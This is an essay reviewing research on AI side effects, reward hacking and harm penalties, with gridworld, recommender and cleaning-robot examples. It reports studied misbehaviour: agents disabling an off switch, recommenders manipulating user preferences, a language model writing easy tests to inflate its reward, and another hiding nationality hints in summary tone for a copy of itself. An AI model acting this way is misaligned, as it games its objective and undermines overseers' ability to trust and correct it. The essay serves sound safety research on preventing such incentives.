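Offsetting means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already warned that an agent whose effects are measured against inaction may finish its task and then restore the outcome the task was supposed to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase that will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless someone intervenes. The agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off the belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline,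 so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt.

A stepwise baseline avoids this. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it off, so the agent has no deviation from the baseline to undo.

But sometimes the designer wants the agent to offset its effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase inside and break it. A stepwise penalty with look-ahead counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the door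 stays shut and the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

### What the experiments found

The experiments use gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents with every combination of three baselines and several measures of deviation, 20 times each. Each board had a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden score. A failure in the table below therefore means that none of the eight values fixed the behaviour.

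| Board and wanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leave a dish on a belt for a diner to eat | Took the dish, under relative reachability and attainable utility | Left the dish | Left the dish |
| Vase: take a vase off a belt and leave it off | Left it off | Put it back, under most penalties | Left it off |
| Box: push a box aside without jamming it into a corner | Safe, under relative reachability and attainable utility | Safe, under the same two | Safe, under the same two |

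The agents whose baseline was the starting state took the sushi because a diner eating it would change the world permanently, and they were penalized even for changes they hadn't caused. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, failed on the box board with all three baselines. Every route to the goal was irreversible, so the penalty for jamming the box into a corner was no larger than the penalty for moving it safely.

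The vase board produced some exceptions. Some penalties counted only irreversible losses, and since the agent could always put the vase back, lifting it off the belt incurred no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset. A fourth board had an off switch. Under the inaction baseline, some of the penalties that counted only losses led agents to disable the switch, while the penalties that counted any change did not.

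In 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. With an inaction baseline running from the start, it never took the sushi, and it avoided all damage on the three other boards where exact calculation was possible. On the largest board, a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network to approximate that method still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

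These results show clearly that an agent needs some baseline to avoid interfering with what other people are doing. They are weaker evidence about offsetting, because the vase on the 2020 boards stood in the agent's path rather than on a belt, and none of the boards contained the open door. The experimental evidence that the inaction baseline causes unwanted offsetting comes from 2018, while the case for how it handles wanted offsetting rests on the worked example of the door.

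### Telling the two kinds of offsetting apart

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that designers use the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing its own task. If the agent earns 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt, it has no reason to put the vase back.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three objections to rewarding an agent for staying in the finished state. A reward large enough to keep the agent there may also lead it to ignore the harm that comes with that state. Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task also has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that existing baselines either removed all offsetting or allowed both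 kinds, and that the problem remained unsolved. They suggested drawing a causal graph, forbidding the agent to undo consequences of reaching the goal, and letting it undo everything else. This method needs a causal graph and a definite goal, and they left the general case open.

Another option is to restart the do-nothing baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward. This handles both examples. After the agent lifts the vase off the belt, the new baseline has the vase off the belt. In the shop example, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the shop, so the old baseline still applies when it walks through the door. However, a robot rewarded for each cleaning would restart the baseline often. It could loosen a lid, then clean a genuine mess to restart the baseline, and the coming leak would count as normal unless the designer also looked ahead for delayed effects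 at each restart.

Later proposals have mostly been compromises. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest having the agent plan over a limited period and comparing the plan with inaction from the start of that period. This permits short-term offsetting, such as closing the door, and discourages the agent from reversing old changes, which people may have come to rely on. The comparison still misses harm that appears after the period ends. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and penalizes only changes for the worse.

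Much of this difficulty disappears when the comparison is signed, with improvements counted as positive and harms as negative. Suppose an intact vase is worth 10. Lifting it off the belt earns 10 and putting it back loses 10, so the agent leaves it off. With look-ahead, opening the front door loses 10 and closing it earns the 10 back, so the agent closes it. The agent gains nothing by going back and forth in either case. A penalty can't do this because it never restores the reward it has subtracted, and because it penalizes rescues and breakages alike as changes.

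Somebody still has to decide that an intact vase is better than a broken one, the judgement that side-effect penalties were designed to avoid. Lindner and colleagues doubt that designers can avoid making it. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it would release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. A penalty on all change would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

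Anyone who rewards repairs has already made this judgement about one kind of harm, so the messes can be given a signed score. The carpets and vases that nobody thought to score may still need a penalty, which brings the offsetting problem with it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a signed comparison at the largest scale, with the value of the future with no agent deployed as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that line without causing a catastrophe, so the paper adds a second, much lower reference point to measure how bad an outcome is.

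### When doing nothing is dangerous or unpredictable

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Krakovna and colleagues observe that it makes a car on a winding road crash. Under a stepwise penalty, an agent driving the car could spill coffee on the seats without being penalized, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A signed stepwise score without look-ahead is worse, because it would reward the agent at every bend for avoiding a crash that threatens only because the agent is driving. The agent would then do best to choose the road with the most bends. Starting the comparison with the car parked removes this reward. But as Lindner and colleagues point out, even inaction from the start is unsafe if the agent takes over from a human at full speed.

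Someone who understands driving has to specify a safer default, such as staying in the lane. Look-ahead has a related weakness, because the simulated agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and then can't prepare to land. They propose simulating the agent's actual policy after each action instead.

Some environments are so sensitive that any action changes a great deal. A robot crossing a room may slightly alter the air, and eventually the weather. If the designer penalizes every difference from the inaction baseline, a large penalty will make the agent do nothing, while a smaller one will let it cause real harm that the designer can't distinguish from the noise. Naiff and Goel conclude that only the predictable effects of an action should count.

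Here too a signed score does better, at least on average. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, whatever the robot does. If the designer simulates the actual world and the baseline separately, the vase breaks in only one of them in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. A penalty lowers the robot's reward in all of these cases. A signed score lowers it in half of them and raises it in the other half, so the average effect is zero, though the noise will slow learning. Krakovna and colleagues would fix the penalty by giving both worlds the same chance events, but they doubt that this is possible outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues would compare probabilities instead of single histories.

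The comparison also needs a starting time, and any harm done before then is treated as already there when the agent arrived. Suppose the robot works two six-step shifts and the designer takes a new inaction baseline at the start of each. An honest robot earns 11 in the first shift and nothing in the second, because the room is already clean. A robot that cleans both messes, waits twice and then spills twice earns 8 in the first shift. It starts the second with two messes, cleans them for another 11, and finishes with 19. With one baseline for both shifts, the honest robot would earn 23 and the other would still earn 19. Russell and Norvig's agent, which brings in a load of dirt each morning, exploits the same kind of reset. A factory paid for cutting its emissions below a baseline based on its own past output also has an opportunity to gain by doing more harm before the baseline is set.

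## Removing the agent's stake in how much harm there is to repair

When a baseline restarts, an agent rewarded for repairs can gain from damage it did before the restart, because that damage leaves more to repair. Another family of proposals removes that gain. The designer still rewards each repair, but scores every action as if the agent could not affect how much harm there is.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) presents an early version of the idea, which came from Chris Olah. In Taylor's example, an AI system could rewrite the program that determines its reward. Under the proposed objective, the system picks the action with the highest expected reward, not counting any reward that would come from changing the program, so it has no reason to change the program. A cleaning robot could likewise try to clean as much as it can, not counting any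 cleaning made possible by its own spills.

### Tracing the path from harm to reward

To leave out one route to reward, the designer first needs to know what the routes are, and a causal influence diagram shows them. It has decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent tries to maximize, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Decision analysts had long used similar diagrams to help people choose well. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them to work out which variables a trained system would benefit from observing or changing.

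An agent has a control incentive over some feature X if it has something to gain by influencing X. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that in a diagram with a single decision, a control incentive over X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones, who wants green grass and is deciding whether to run his sprinkler. The weather affects the grass, but the sprinkler doesn't affect the weather. No path runs from his decision through the weather, so he has no control incentive over it, even though he would like rain.

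The exact definition of a control incentive uses two copies of the agent's decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has a control incentive over X if changing the first copy would change its expected reward. Suppose a robot is in a clean room and earns a reward of 1 each time it cleans up a mess. Setting the first copy to "spill" would give it a mess to clean later, so it has a control incentive over the number of messes.

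The test shows only whether a control incentive is possible. There is none without a path, whatever the numbers are. If a path exists, some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. For example, a robot with six messes and six steps has a path from spilling to reward, but a seventh mess would not increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is, and that drawing them requires knowing the causal relationships.

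Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may gain by making the user's opinions more predictable. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original opinions predicts. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the system earns no reward from the change.

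A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) describes a site that suggests five posts in turn to a user who leaves as soon as one doesn't appeal. The user clicks on each cat post with a probability of 50%. A first panda post gets a click only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a system that maximizes clicks shows panda posts. If the designer calculates the reward from the user's original opinions, every panda post counts as having a 40% chance of a click. Five panda posts are then worth about 0.66 clicks, so the system shows cat posts.

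### Scoring an action as if it could not change the harm

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed this into a general method for agents that act over many steps. The designer divides the state of the world into a part that the agent may freely use to earn reward and a "delicate" part that it should not use as a means to an end. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths, and here the designer leaves out every path that runs through the delicate part.

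Write Z for the protected part, a for the action under consideration, and π for the policy that the designer assumes the agent will follow afterwards. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest value of

E[U(a, π, Z(a))],

where U is total reward, E means the average over chance events, and Z(a) is the course that the protected part takes if the agent does a. The path-specific objective replaces this with

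E[U(a, π, Z(ā))],

where ā is a default action, such as waiting. The agent's action still has its full effect on everything else, but the protected part follows the course it would have taken under the default. The formal definition also subtracts the score of the default action, which is the same for every a and so doesn't affect the choice.

For the robot, let Z be the number of messes that have ever arrived in the room, including the two at the start, and let S be the number it has removed. The floor holds Z − S messes. The robot earns 1 each time S goes up, and it can raise S only while Z is larger than S. A spill raises Z, so the designer protects Z and makes waiting the default.

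In the six-step room, where no mess comes from outside, Z now stays at 2 whatever the robot considers doing. Honest cleaning scores 2, and so does the loop that spills twice, because in the designer's calculation the spills add no mess and the last two cleanings remove nothing. Any effort penalty then makes honest cleaning the better option, as it did under potential-based reward.

The next table shows what happens in a clean room with two steps left, and then with one step left after a spill.

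| Situation and choice | +1 per cleaning | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, two steps left: wait twice | 0 | 0 |
| Clean floor, two steps left: spill, then clean | 1 | 0 |
| Puddle on the floor, one step left: wait | 0 | 0 |
| Puddle on the floor, one step left: clean | 1 | 1 |

The robot gains nothing by spilling at the moment when it could choose to spill. Once there is a puddle, though, the puddle is part of the current state, and no default action at the last step can remove it. Cleaning it up earns the robot a full point, whether the robot, a diner or the wind caused it.

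A single fixed score could get the robot to clean up spills without rewarding it for causing them only by penalizing abandoned spills. The path-specific objective needs no such penalty because it recalculates the score at every step. Before a spill, it gives no credit for cleaning the spill up later, but after the spill it does. The designer therefore has to train the robot on scores from the altered calculation. If the designer instead used the total reward collected in the real room, where spilling and then cleaning still earns a reward of 1, the robot would again have a reason to make spills so it could clean them up.

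If the designer cut only the direct arrow from the action to Z, the protected part of the state, the action could still affect Z indirectly. A robot could leave a full bucket where people walk and wait for somebody to trip. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also cut the arrows to Z from the rest of the state. The bucket's position can still affect how quickly the robot mops, but it can't add messes to the calculation. The same cut deals with the loosened lid from the stepwise baseline. When the robot considers loosening the lid, the designer calculates future messes as if the robot had waited, so the leak doesn't affect the score.

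The result depends on which variable the designer protects. If Z were the number of messes on the floor, instead of the number that have arrived, the robot would gain nothing from cleaning, because cleaning works by changing that number. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports this problem in one of two small games between a signaller and another player. In the first game, a signaller that is sometimes weak can pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. After the researchers cut the arrow from the signaller's move to the other player's decision, the signaller learned to behave honestly. In the second, the signaller knows a number on which the other player is betting, and it usually gains when the bet is right but occasionally gains more by misleading. The signaller could earn reward only by influencing the other player, so after the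 same cut it learned nothing. A different method, which checked each new policy for deception before accepting it, produced the best honest policy in both games.

### Three ways to estimate the undisturbed course

The designer has to estimate Z(ā), the course that the protected part would have taken without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- With a default policy, the designer simulates the world under some policy that people trust and uses the protected part from that simulation.
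- With assumed dynamics, the designer skips the agent and writes down a rule for how the protected part usually changes from one state to the next.
- With a fixed state, the designer simply holds the protected part at its present value.

They consider the default policy the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A rule for the dynamics requires only knowing how the protected part tends to develop. A fixed state requires only a record of that part's present value, and it works best when little would have changed anyway.

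In a busy canteen these choices lead to different behaviour. Suppose one mess is already on the floor, two more arrive at every step, and six steps remain. The robot can clean one mess per step with its ordinary mop, for a total of 6, or spend the first step fetching a larger mop and then clean two per step, for a total of 10. A simulation in which the robot stands still and a rule of two messes per step would both include the new messes, so under either one the robot fetches the larger mop. With Z held fixed, the calculation includes only the mess already on the floor, so the robot scores 1 with either mop and has no reason to fetch the larger one.

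A comment under Taylor's post raises the same issue about shutting down an AI system. The commenter wants a system that notices signs of an approaching shutdown and limits the damage without trying to influence whether the shutdown happens. An agent that ignores everything connected with the protected part can't do this, but a forecast that starts from the current state and leaves out only the agent's influence makes it possible, at least in the canteen example.

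The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose the canteen's designer updates the assumed number of arrivals each week from the robot's own logs. A robot that plans more than a week ahead could then spill on Monday to raise next week's forecast, and with it its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues also require that the estimate not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because the usual guarantees that learning will converge assume this.

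### An ice cream and a person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on a small task with three actions. The agent's goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, so trying to take it achieves nothing. The agent can also push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

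An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path. The researchers compared the reward with a second score, which subtracted 11 for barging and represented what the designer would have wanted. They held the person's position fixed for the path-specific agent.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward after charging 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
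| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one after an accidental barge | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent never received the penalty of 11, so it behaved well without anyone telling it how bad barging was. The third row shows how it reacts to accidents. The gap of 0.53 between the two scores implies that it barged by mistake in about one run in twenty. Once the person was in the river, it took the short path and collected 10. Likewise, the robot had no reason to create its accidental puddle but will make use of it.

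The agent can't help the person out of the water in this task, so the task doesn't test repair. The researchers also point out that in such a simple setting a designer could just penalize barging. The example demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show whether it works when people can't list or quantify the harm.

### A recommender that changes what people like

The second experiment used a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. Neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user and receive a reward of 1 per click. Clicking makes users visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever the network shows them. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. Over time, this selection favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

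Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the recommender influence users' loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly win visitors by serving them well. They calculated the score that decides which networks get copied as if preferences had developed undisturbed. They tried all three estimates of that development: a default policy that recommends at random, a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at each step, and the users' initial preferences.

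Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three removed similar amounts of the drift in preferences, though none removed all of it, and the default policy removed slightly more than the other two. The networks stayed about as accurate as before, loyalty changed just as much, and training took less than 15% longer.

But the drift continued even with random recommendations, because in this simulation people always become more interested in what they see. Accurate recommendations change users' interests faster, since an accurate network shows each user the same topics repeatedly. A rival method from Krueger and colleagues gives further evidence of this. It moves networks between groups of users so that a network doesn't benefit from users it has changed. This reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it later made the networks more accurate and produced more drift.

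A network with no incentive to change people's tastes still changed them by performing its task well. The researchers didn't score how good or bad the remaining drift was, because they didn't claim to know what should happen to people's preferences.

### Indifferent to harm

A path-specific objective makes the agent indifferent to the protected part, so the agent has no reason to avoid harming it. The robot therefore gains nothing by causing spills or by preventing them.

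Suppose a room has twelve messes, and in each of six steps the robot can use either a careful stroke, which removes one mess, or a hasty one, which removes two and splashes three new ones. Under the path-specific objective, with arrivals protected, the careful robot scores 6 and leaves six messes, while the hasty robot scores 12 and leaves eighteen. A plain reward of 1 per mess cleaned gives the same scores, so the path-specific objective has not helped. The robot splashes because the faster stroke is messy, not because it wants more to clean, and the objective doesn't count the new messes against it. A penalty of one point for each mess present after each step would give −51 for careful work and −93 for hasty work.

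Farquhar and colleagues make this limit part of their definitions. They call a part of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it, and stable if side effects are unlikely to. They compare a part that is both to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed correctly in the right places but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. Their method is safe only for stable parts. Requiring a user to type out a command before deleting files similarly prevents accidents but wouldn't stop somebody who wanted to delete them.

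A single example can show that something is unstable, as the random recommendations did. The paper says that proving stability seems hard, and that stability is a matter of degree. It suggests that stability may be a reasonable assumption for the program that calculates an agent's reward, which engineers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. It also argues that several earlier methods relied on stability without acknowledging it. I find the reward program a more convincing example than political preferences, because a recommender may reach far more people, far more often, than most of the influences that political beliefs have withstood.

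Dirt on a floor is not stable, since careless work makes more of it. It is also easy to count, while the method is meant for things that are hard to score, either because no agreed ranking exists, because the law forbids rewarding an agent for moving the quantity (a market price, for instance), or because the agent could disable the penalty. A chatbot rewarded for calming distressed users suits the method better than a cleaning robot does. Its designers may be unable to say what mood a person should be in, but they can ensure that the chatbot gains nothing by upsetting people first.

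### Calculating a world that never happens

Armstrong and Gorman object that cutting a path in the diagram may not remove the behaviour. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent and earns money when the player buys a weapon. The game can choose an opponent with a longsword or one with an equally good but flashy and expensive mace. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and buys it. To protect the player's opinion of the weapons, the designer scores each match as if that opinion had not changed.

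Losing to the mace also teaches the player how to use one. In all the data, players who learned about the mace also came to overrate it, so the system can explain their purchases equally well by their opinion of the mace or by their knowledge of it. If it attributes the purchases to knowledge, holding opinion fixed changes nothing, and it keeps pushing the mace. More data may not help much. If a few players learn to use the mace without overrating it, they will be unusual, such as an artist who buys it for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of everyone on them.

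The robot could fail in the same way. Suppose a learned model predicts how many messes the robot will clean from the count of messes that have arrived and a reading from a moisture sensor. A spill raises both. The designer holds the count constant, but if the model has learned to rely on the sensor, it still predicts more cleaning after a spill, so the robot spills. Holding the sensor reading constant as well would solve this case, but only if the designer knows that the model uses it.

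One of the researchers behind the incentive test agreed in the comments that an agent can influence X without a control incentive over it, especially when X and the reward are statistically related. They had therefore renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive", to make clear that it covers only what an agent influences as a means to reward. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating X. I think he is right about learned models. The theorem applies to an agent that is optimal for the diagram with the path removed, and a designer doesn't get that agent by using a model that predicts wrongly in worlds it has never seen.

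Another problem would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the robot puts its bucket by the door, which speeds up mopping but also makes people trip. Calculating the path-specific score requires the robot's mopping speed with the bucket by the door and the number of people who would have tripped had it been in the cupboard. No experiment can put the bucket in both places at once. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which implies that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step.

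They reply that a simulator can calculate both halves separately, and that under milder assumptions designers may at least be able to bound the answer. They add that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, provided it doesn't depend on the agent's action. If the designer assumes two new messes per step when there is only one, the robot may fetch a mop it doesn't need, but it still gains nothing by spilling. This answer is good when the designer writes the calculation by hand, but weaker when a learned model fills in part of it, as in the game.

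The paper lists other practical obstacles. Somebody has to divide the world into nodes, observe at least some of the protected part, and make what the paper describes as a complicated ethical decision about which parts deserve protection.

### Language models

Research on language models has used causal influence diagrams more than the path-specific objective. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes agents that draw a causal influence diagram of their task before acting and revise it as they go. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalize the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closer to the path-specific objective, since it tries to make a learned reward independent of irrelevant features of an answer, such as its length. None of these approaches changes what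 an agent gains from harm it could later repair.

The nearest application is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, to which an overseer adds approval for actions that look useful for the future. The paper uses the same graphical test to prove that when the agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over its current state, reward and approval, but none over later states or rewards. A robot trained this way gains nothing from causing a spill, because the reward for cleaning it up comes a step later, but it still earns 1 for cleaning a puddle that is already there.

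*MONA* tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which raised its later reward even though its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA training, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Writing easy tests resembles causing a harm in order to repair it, because in both cases an early action makes later reward easier to collect without doing what the designer wanted.

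The overseer has to base approval on what it expects an action to lead to, not on what actually follows. A second task showed why. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The simulated data made nationality useful for the decision. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy acted on the hints. A cleaning robot would have the same problem if the designer judged each action by letting a frozen copy of the robot finish the shift and counting its cleanings. Causing a spill would earn approval because the frozen copy would mop it up.

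*MONA* doesn't stop the agent from obtaining reward improperly within a single step, so a model could still plant and correct an error in one answer if the designer treats the whole answer as a step. The agent also misses good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers wrote in early 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need the method.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined one of the simpler tasks from the *MONA* paper, in which an agent on a small grid can block a camera and then score twice. In the released data, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval led to it in none. Heath then replaced perfect approval with approval from a learned model. The best version also produced no cheating, but the agent did what the designer wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under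 perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. Because the agent had barely learned the task, it had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

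## Charging the agent for the harm it causes

Under a path-specific objective, the hasty robot splashes three new messes with every stroke because it isn't penalized for them. The designer could make the penalty for each new mess equal to the reward for cleaning one up. But then, as with potential-based reward, a robot that spills and cleans up gets zero net reward, and a small scoring error can make spilling worthwhile. Making the penalty for a harm larger than any reward the agent can get for repairing it gives a safety margin. To do this, the designer has to define which harms the agent caused, and somebody has to detect them.

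### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned a definition from moral philosophy into a formula. On the philosophers' account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a default action, written ā, which somebody has to choose for each case. If the agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

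h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here U is the person's utility, Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and the sum runs over its possible values y*. The probabilities are conditional on what actually happened. Because of the maximum, only outcomes better than the actual one count towards harm. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

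The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% survive. But anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its harm is zero. Someone who dies after treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving untreated, so its average harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

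Treatment 2 also rescues more of the people whom the disease would have killed, with an average benefit of 0.4 compared with 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's average gain over the default always equals its benefit minus its harm. An agent that maximizes average utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. To make it prefer treatment 1, they subtract the harm again, with a weight λ:

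V = U − λh.

At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In general, the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only if it comes with at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

For agents that act repeatedly, Richens and colleagues apply the charge at each step, comparing that step's reward with what the default action would have earned. In the six-step room, suppose the reward at each step is the drop in the number of messes and the default action is to wait. Cleaning a mess still earns 1, but a spill earns −1 where waiting would have earned 0, so the harm is 1 and the robot loses 1 + λ in total.

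| Actions | Fall in the number of messes | With the harm charge |
|---|---|---|
| clean, clean, wait, wait, wait, wait | 2 | 2 |
| clean, clean, spill, clean, spill, clean | 2 | 2 − 2λ |
| spill, spill, clean, clean, clean, clean | 2 | 2 − 2λ |
| wait six times | 0 | 0 |

Each create-and-repair loop used to break even and now loses λ. In a clean room with two steps left, waiting twice scores 0, spilling and then cleaning scores −λ, and spilling and leaving the puddle scores −1 − λ. The robot therefore has reason to avoid spills and to clean up after its accidents.

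The extra charge also compensates for scoring mistakes. If the scorer misses one spill in ten, the agent earns an average of 1 − 0.9(1 + λ) per loop, which is negative for any λ above about 0.11.

The designer must measure harm by the condition of the room, not by the reward for cleaning. If the robot's only reward is +1 per cleaning, spilling and waiting both earn 0 at that step. The shortfall in the formula is then zero, and the robot earns a full point each time it spills and cleans up.

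The extra penalty λ misses delayed damage, such as a leak from a loosened lid, just as the stepwise baseline did without look-ahead. The robot loses 1 for the leak and earns 1 for mopping it up, but never incurs λ. Looking ahead from each action solves the problem here too.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) also measures harm one step at a time, but penalizes the share of people who do worse than they would under a reference action. In its example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate. At that step, surgery yields an average of 3 per patient and medication 2.75, so the agent switches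 if the penalty weight is above 0.5.

### What outcome statistics leave out

Richens and colleagues prove that an ordinary objective, such as one that gives a worse score to deaths after treatment 2, can't produce the same caution in every environment. They call an objective factual if it is the average of some score that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. For any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise that leads an agent maximizing it to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if an alternative does at least as well on average and causes less harm. The theorem requires a default and at least two other actions, none of which has a worst outcome as good as another's best.

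Treatment 2 shows why. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with the drug. If the allergic patients would all have died without the drug, it harms nobody. If they would all have recovered without it, it harms 20% of patients. The trial results are the same in both cases, so a factual objective gives the drug the same score, although a harm-averse doctor would want different scores.

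The theorem is a limited objection to ordinary objectives because it proves that a bad environment exists without showing that an agent is likely to encounter one. A harm-averse agent also has to know which of the two cases it is in, which it can't learn from the trial. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has a correct causal model. In the six-step room, where the result of each action is certain, a penalty for every mess rules out the loop without counterfactuals.

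Another of their examples distinguishes harm aversion from risk aversion. Alice makes an $80 investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalizes variance never makes the $10 trade, because it penalizes itself for ordinary market swings and so prefers to shrink or cancel the investment.

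A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9. Below that, it also multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. So a small charge for harm may not change what the assistant does when the harmful action also brings a large average gain.

Richens and colleagues also applied their method to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model that other researchers had fitted to randomized trials, with improvement in symptoms as the utility and no drug as the default. Average improvement was greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Choosing a dose that halved the harm reduced the drug's effect by only 0.2%, and choosing one that cut the harm by 90% reduced the effect by 2%.

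These percentages describe very small harms. With the published parameters, the formula gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, and an average harm of about 0.005 points. Only about one patient in 240 would have worse symptoms on the drug than off it, which is why λ has to be so large to affect the dose. The calculation leaves out side effects, and nobody has tested the recommended doses on patients by this measure. The calculation does show that caution can sacrifice little benefit, because a dose slightly below the best one works almost as well.

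### When something else would have done the damage

Suppose two robots share a room. Each earns 1 per cleaning and loses 2 for any harm it causes, and the second robot will tip over a bucket unless the first one does. The first robot tips it over and mops up. If it had waited, the floor would have been just as wet, so by the counterfactual test it did no harm. The second robot didn't touch the bucket, so neither is penalized and the first robot keeps its point. They can swap roles next time.

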